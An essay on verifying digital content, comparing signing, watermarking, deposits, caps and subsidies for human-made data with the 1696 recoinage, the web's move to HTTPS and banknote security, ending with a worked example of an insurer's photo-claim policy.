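Labelling content leaves readers to decide how to respond. In 1696 Parliament went further and stopped people from paying with clipped coins. No single authority could do the same for information, but a court can decide what it will accept as proof, and an insurer can decide which photographs will support a claim. A recoinage of information would therefore have to change what an institution accepts for a particular purpose. People could keep the old files and use them for everything else.

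### Five options

An institution or a government has five main options, and can combine them.

| Option | Best case | Main objection | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign genuine material | A publisher wants people to recognise its own work | Honest people without the tools look suspect | Content Credentials |
| Mark generated material | The maker has no wish to hide the use of AI | Deceivers remove the mark or use a generator that adds none | Watermarks under the EU's AI Act |
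| Refuse unmarked material for a particular use | Nearly everyone can already supply the marked kind | Some genuine material gets turned away | Chrome's warning before unencrypted web pages |
| Rely on named publishers | Somebody with a reputation and money answers for mistakes | Newcomers and anonymous sources have neither | The EU's exemption for text with a responsible editor |
| Make submission costly | Bad submissions arrive in bulk | Honest people with little money stay away | Court penalties for invented citations |

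Apple's Reference Image is the most thorough attempt so far to sign genuine pictures. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each camera sensor creates its own secret key in the factory and signs the unprocessed data, along with the earliest time the photographer could have taken the picture. The phone adds the latest possible time soon afterwards. Apple's servers check all this and put the same signature on every customer's finished picture, so the signature doesn't identify the phone. If one sensor's pictures start to look physically wrong, Apple can revoke only that sensor's pictures, whereas Nikon had to revoke every certificate it had issued.

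Apple (2026) argues that C2PA records are weaker because a failure at any point in the chain of edits can corrupt them without the viewer knowing. But Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) raised the same problem, and objected that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks that the subject was three-dimensional, but doesn't cover video.

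The essay *Why watermarking deepfakes is useless, and what we should do instead* compares requiring marks on AI content to requiring forgers to print "fake" on their money. This is a good argument against relying on marks to stop fraud, but most generated content isn't fraudulent, and the essay accepts that labels can prevent misunderstandings. It favors letting readers know who sent the content. The sender needn't give a legal name, since a signature can also show that the same unnamed person has posted reliably for years. That person has a reputation to lose, although the victim of a false report would have trouble suing someone known only by a pseudonym.

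### Deposits, caps and proof of personhood

Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues (2025), in *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust*, propose that writers put up a bond to back their factual claims. Anyone who disputes a claim must match the bond, and a jury decides who is right. The winner and the jurors share the loser's bond. Suppose each bond is £100 and the jurors get £20 of the loser's. A challenger stands to gain £80 or lose £100, so she should go ahead only if she is more than about 56 percent sure of winning.

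The jury is the weak point. If 30 percent of the people in a large jury pool are conspiring, they will hold a majority on about 8 percent of 11-person juries. By the paper's formula, the risk is at most about 0.03 percent for a jury of 101, but each juror would then earn 20 pence for reading the evidence and writing an assessment. Barbosa and colleagues expect content with larger bonds to get more prominence, which would favour rich authors. They call their paper exploratory.

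Deposits suit claims that are easy to check. The maintainers of a program like cURL can test whether a reported security flaw exists. If they paid £500 for each real flaw and kept a £30 deposit for each false report, someone whose reports are right 5 percent of the time would lose an average of £3.50 per report, while someone who is right 60 percent of the time would gain £288. But a student who can't spare £30 may not report a real flaw.

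Caps avoid that problem. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health limited each lead researcher to six grant applications a year, after some had used AI to submit large numbers of them. A cap works only if one person can't apply under several names, and enforcing this is the best use for proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to a single human being. Barros (2025), in *Proof of Humanity*, suggests that phone companies could provide this proof, since they already know their subscribers, but offers only a concept with no working system or tests. Such proof also wouldn't show that a person wrote the text, because a verified person can still paste in a generated essay, though using AI to write something doesn't make it false.

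### How the web moved to HTTPS

The recoinage of 1696 raises questions that apply to any plan to move to a verified standard. Will enough verified material be ready before people refuse the old kind? Who will bear the loss? Will good material still go elsewhere for a better price, as the new silver did? Who will check the verifiers? The web's move to HTTPS is a useful case because many sites had switched before browsers began marking all HTTP pages as "not secure".

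HTTPS is the secure way to load a web page. A certificate shows the browser that it has reached the site named in the address, and encryption stops anyone along the way from reading or altering the page. A secure page can still be false, just as a signed photograph can, and a scammer can get a certificate for their own site.

Certificates used to be fairly expensive and annoying to install, according to *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates* (Let's Encrypt, 2025). Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, produced its first certificate in September 2015. It gave certificates away and used software to issue and renew them. Most browsers did not yet trust the new issuer, so IdenTrust, an established one, vouched for it. Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016 and its billionth in 2020.

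Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that the share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS rose from 30 to 45 percent in 2015 to 95 to 99 percent by around 2020. Let's Encrypt's figures, from Firefox, show a rise from under 30 percent to about 80 percent worldwide. Aas (2025), who runs the organisation behind Let's Encrypt, puts the starting point at 39 percent in *A Note from our Executive Director*. Chrome and Firefox have different users, so the levels needn't match, but both sets of figures show most of the change happening within about five years.

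Google made Chrome's warnings stronger as unencrypted pages became rarer. For years Chrome only labelled these pages "Not Secure". In 2022 Google offered a setting that made Chrome ask for permission before opening an unencrypted page. In October 2025 it announced that this would become the default a year later. It planned to switch the setting on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen extra protection, and all users got it in October 2026. In 2015 the setting could have triggered a warning on more than half of page loads, but in Google's trial the median user saw fewer than one warning a week.

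According to DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, the label wasn't enough because people often overlooked it and it appeared only after the connection had exposed them. Asking people before the page opens at least gives them the chance to turn back.

Google also made an exception for sites that could not easily comply. The settings page of a home router often has the address 192.168.0.1, which millions of other routers share, so no certificate issuer can confirm who owns it. Chrome doesn't warn about such private addresses by default. For public sites, people can click through the warning, and Chrome doesn't repeat it for sites they visit regularly.

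Free certificates and warnings spread during the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the move to HTTPS. But the order matters for media, because signed news photographs are roughly where HTTPS was before free certificates. If a platform put a warning on every unsigned picture now, nearly every picture would carry one.

### Replacing the keys of a quarter of the web

The system also has a way to withdraw trust from issuers, which Google is now using on a large scale. Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (3 December 2026) that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificates from issuers whose keys use P-256, a common method. Visitors to affected sites will see a full-page warning. Google hasn't disclosed what is wrong with P-256.

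Hurst (2026), in *Where else does P-256 live?*, gives three reasons why the web can make this change in about fifteen weeks. Browser makers decide which issuers to trust, so they can set a date and enforce it. Most certificates last only 90 days and renew automatically. Every browser already accepts the replacements. About a quarter of the web's certificates come from the affected issuers, but more than 99 percent of those will expire before the deadline, so most site owners won't have to do anything.

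American caller ID lacks one of these conditions. Phone companies sign each call to vouch for the number, and 16 of the 19 top-level keys behind the system use P-256. The regulator could set a date there too, but P-256 is the only method the standard requires every company to support for signing calls, so all of them must first upgrade the equipment that signs and checks calls.

Photographs are even harder to move to a new standard than websites, because a running site can get a new certificate but nobody can retake last year's photograph. C2PA's standard also allows P-256 signatures, so if someone learned to forge them, a signature on an old news picture would lose much of its value. An archive could reduce the damage by adding a second signature with a stronger key while people still trusted the first. The second signature would show that the file already existed in its present form when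 the archive signed it.

The rule mainly affected the company that made it. Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, counted the affected certificates and found that Google's own issuing business accounted for about two-thirds of them. A rule that burdens its author most is less likely to be meant to harm competitors, but Google might not always be the company most affected.

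APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) mentions earlier concerns about why browsers trusted particular issuers. Outsiders can now do some checking because issuers record certificates in public logs, which Hurst used for his count. In another recent case, a security researcher told Google that the secret keys of eight issuing authorities under eMudhra had leaked. C2PA also has a list of trusted issuers, but the tools that accepted the revoked Nikon certificate show that a list does little good if nobody checks for revocations.

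### What banknotes add

In one way, a banknote is more like a digital file than a silver coin was, because the paper is worth almost nothing and the note's value depends on who issued it. Central banks therefore give people several ways to check who issued a note, depending on the equipment they have.

Shoppers can feel a banknote's raised print, hold the note up to see the watermark and tilt it to see the hologram change. Cashiers can use an ultraviolet lamp or a magnifying glass. Central banks keep other features secret and check them with sorting machines when notes come back. A forged note that fools a shopper still has to pass the checks at the shop's bank, and publishing the simple checks doesn't reveal the secret ones.

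A provenance system could copy this arrangement, with a simple display for readers, a more detailed tool for newsrooms and private tests for forensic laboratories. But videos, unlike banknotes, don't regularly return to an institution that checks them. A forged €50 note usually reaches a bank when a shop deposits its takings, while a forged video can circulate in family group chats for years without reaching anyone who would test it.

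Central banks also persuaded manufacturers to help. Many notes carry a pattern of small rings, and some colour copiers block copying when they detect it. Since 2003 Photoshop has included software, supplied by a group of central banks, that blocks images of banknotes. These barriers mostly stop casual forgers. AI companies can similarly block their generators from imitating a real politician's voice. Their job is harder because they have billions of people to protect, compared with a few hundred current banknote designs, and anybody who runs an open-weight model can remove the block.

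The European Central Bank reported that about 554,000 counterfeit euro notes were found in 2024, or 18 for every million genuine notes in circulation. In 1696, perhaps one English coin in ten was counterfeit. Even if the true euro figure were ten times higher, it would be about one note in 5,600, so a shopper who never checks notes takes little risk. Policing and prison sentences account for some of the low rate, and nobody has a comparable rate for media.

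Central banks treat the losses from forged notes and old notes differently. Someone who hands a counterfeit to a bank gets nothing for it, which gives people a reason to check notes but also tempts them to pass bad ones on. Withdrawing a genuine note need not cost its holder anything. The Bank of England issued a plastic £20 note in February 2020 and kept the paper one in circulation until the end of September 2022. It still exchanges the old notes at full value, whereas a spinner who held an old shilling in May 1696 had nowhere to exchange it on those terms.

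### The options against the four questions

| Option | Is enough ready? | Who bears the loss? | Does good material leave? | Who checks the issuer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign genuine material | Not for most news pictures | Witnesses with older devices | A signature pays nothing by itself | Mostly the makers and C2PA |
| Mark generated material | Yes, for the large AI services | People whose honest work gets marked | Marks alone don't raise the pay for careful work | AI companies and regulators |
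| Refuse unmarked material | It depends on the use | Anyone who can't get the mark | Contributors may go somewhere less strict | The institution itself, unless it allows appeals |
| Rely on named publishers | Yes, where such publishers exist | Newcomers | Often behind a paywall | Courts, rivals and readers |
| Make submission costly | Yes, for those who can pay | Honest people who can't | Contributors may go where submission is free | Whoever judges the disputes |

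Refusing unmarked material too early can do the most harm, so this step should come last, and only for uses where people have another way to prove their case. Signing is a safer first step, because a newspaper that signs its pictures harms nobody until readers begin to distrust unsigned ones. Relying on named publishers needs no new technology, and readers of text have to do it anyway, since no signature can show that a reporter's account of a council meeting is fair.

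None of these five ways does much to stop good material from leaving the open web. If advertisers pay by the view, a verified article earns its author no more there than an unverified one. The new silver coins of the 1690s were easy to recognise, but they still left England.

### Paying for human work

A subsidy acts directly on the price of human-made data. In a May 2026 paper, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov models the market for AI training data. In the model, each buyer ignores the benefit that human work brings to later AI models, so the paper adds a payment for every unit of human-made data.

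The best payment in the model is KL(*q*‖*p*) / (2*κ*), where KL(*q*‖*p*) measures how far data containing generated material has drifted from purely human data, and *κ* is the weight given to the harm from that drift. With a drift of 0.34 and the paper's value of 0.85 for *κ*, the payment is 0.20. The formula is a poor guide to how much anyone should pay, because doubling *κ* halves the payment to 0.10, while a subsidy to prevent harm would normally be larger when the harm matters more.

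In the simulation, the subsidy reduced the synthetic share of the training data from 41 to 22 percent and lowered the quality of the resulting models by 1.1 percent. Requiring sellers to disclose where their data came from reduced the share to 28 percent and lowered quality by 0.6 percent. In the paper's assessment, disclosure is almost as good overall and cheaper to run. Both results assume that buyers can detect where data came from and that nobody fakes the evidence.

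The paper also proves a limit on decentralised certification, in which producers vouch for themselves. When only the seller knows whether a text is human or generated, no scheme that relies on what sellers choose to show can both make honesty their best policy and produce the ideal mix in every case. A seller of generated text has the same reason to claim the subsidy as a seller of human text, and can show the same things. The theorem doesn't rule out a scheme that works well in many cases, or one that gathers its own evidence.

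Gathering evidence costs money, though. Suppose a fund pays £10 for each human-written article and audits one in twenty, and an audit always exposes a false claim. A cheat who can generate articles for nothing keeps £10 nineteen times out of twenty, so the fine must exceed £190 to make cheating unprofitable. The paper suggests its theorem favours flat payments for human data, but those payments still have to go to the people who produce it. Salaries for junior reporters or researchers would be easier to check than payments per article, because an employer can see whether somebody turned up and learned the job.

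### A worked case: an insurer's photographs

Suppose a British insurer handles 10,000 claims a year based on customers' photographs of damaged cars and homes. Cheap image editing lets people fake a dent or a burst pipe, so the insurer wants better evidence for new damage over £1,000. Below that amount, a careful check usually costs more than it saves.

It could accept any of three kinds of proof: a photograph taken with the insurer's free app, which signs the picture and asks the customer to move the phone around the damage; a signed photograph from another camera; or a visit from an inspector. The movement makes it harder to pass off a picture on a screen as a real dent. The change would have three stages:

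1. **First year.** The insurer accepts every photograph as before, and records how many would have met the new standard and which customers had trouble.
2. **Second year.** An unsigned photograph leads to a free inspection, and the claim continues in the meantime.
3. **After that.** A photograph alone no longer proves new damage over £1,000 unless it is signed. This stage begins only when at least 95 percent of customers can supply a signed picture, and the free inspections continue for the rest.

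Suppose the insurer still receives 500 claims a year without a signed picture, each worth £2,000, and 95 percent of them are honest. Inspecting them all at £80 each would cost £40,000. Refusing them all would stop £50,000 of fraud but deny honest customers £950,000. The insurer would save the whole £1 million, so it has a strong motive to refuse. It should therefore commit to the inspections in its policy.

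Insurers need a separate rule for old photographs. A customer whose necklace is stolen may have only a picture from 2015, and she can't take another. The insurer should weigh the picture alongside receipts, valuations and statements from people who saw her wear the necklace. It could also invite customers to register photographs of their valuables now, and record the date it receives each one. A registered picture might still be false, but nobody could have made it in response to a later theft.

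Anonymous material mostly comes from other people, such as a passer-by whose dashboard camera filmed the crash. The insurer could use the film as a lead and let the witness give her name to an investigator in confidence. It should never reject a claim because of an anonymous film alone, since the customer could not question whoever made it.

Some honest customers might move to a rival that asks for less proof, but paying verified claims within two days would give them a reason to stay. Dishonest customers would have more reason to leave, which would help this insurer at its rivals' expense. An outside firm could test the app by submitting staged claims, some real and some fake, from cheap and old phones and publishing how often the insurer got them wrong. If a camera maker withdrew a certificate, the insurer would offer the affected customers inspections and would not treat them as suspects.

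An insurer that rejects a claim should tell the customer in writing what evidence is missing, and a second claims handler should review the decision without relying on the app's result. The customer could respond with a mechanic's report or a neighbour's statement. If that evidence showed the damage, she wouldn't have to prove that her photograph was real. If the insurer still refused, she could take the dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and whose decision binds the insurer if she accepts it.
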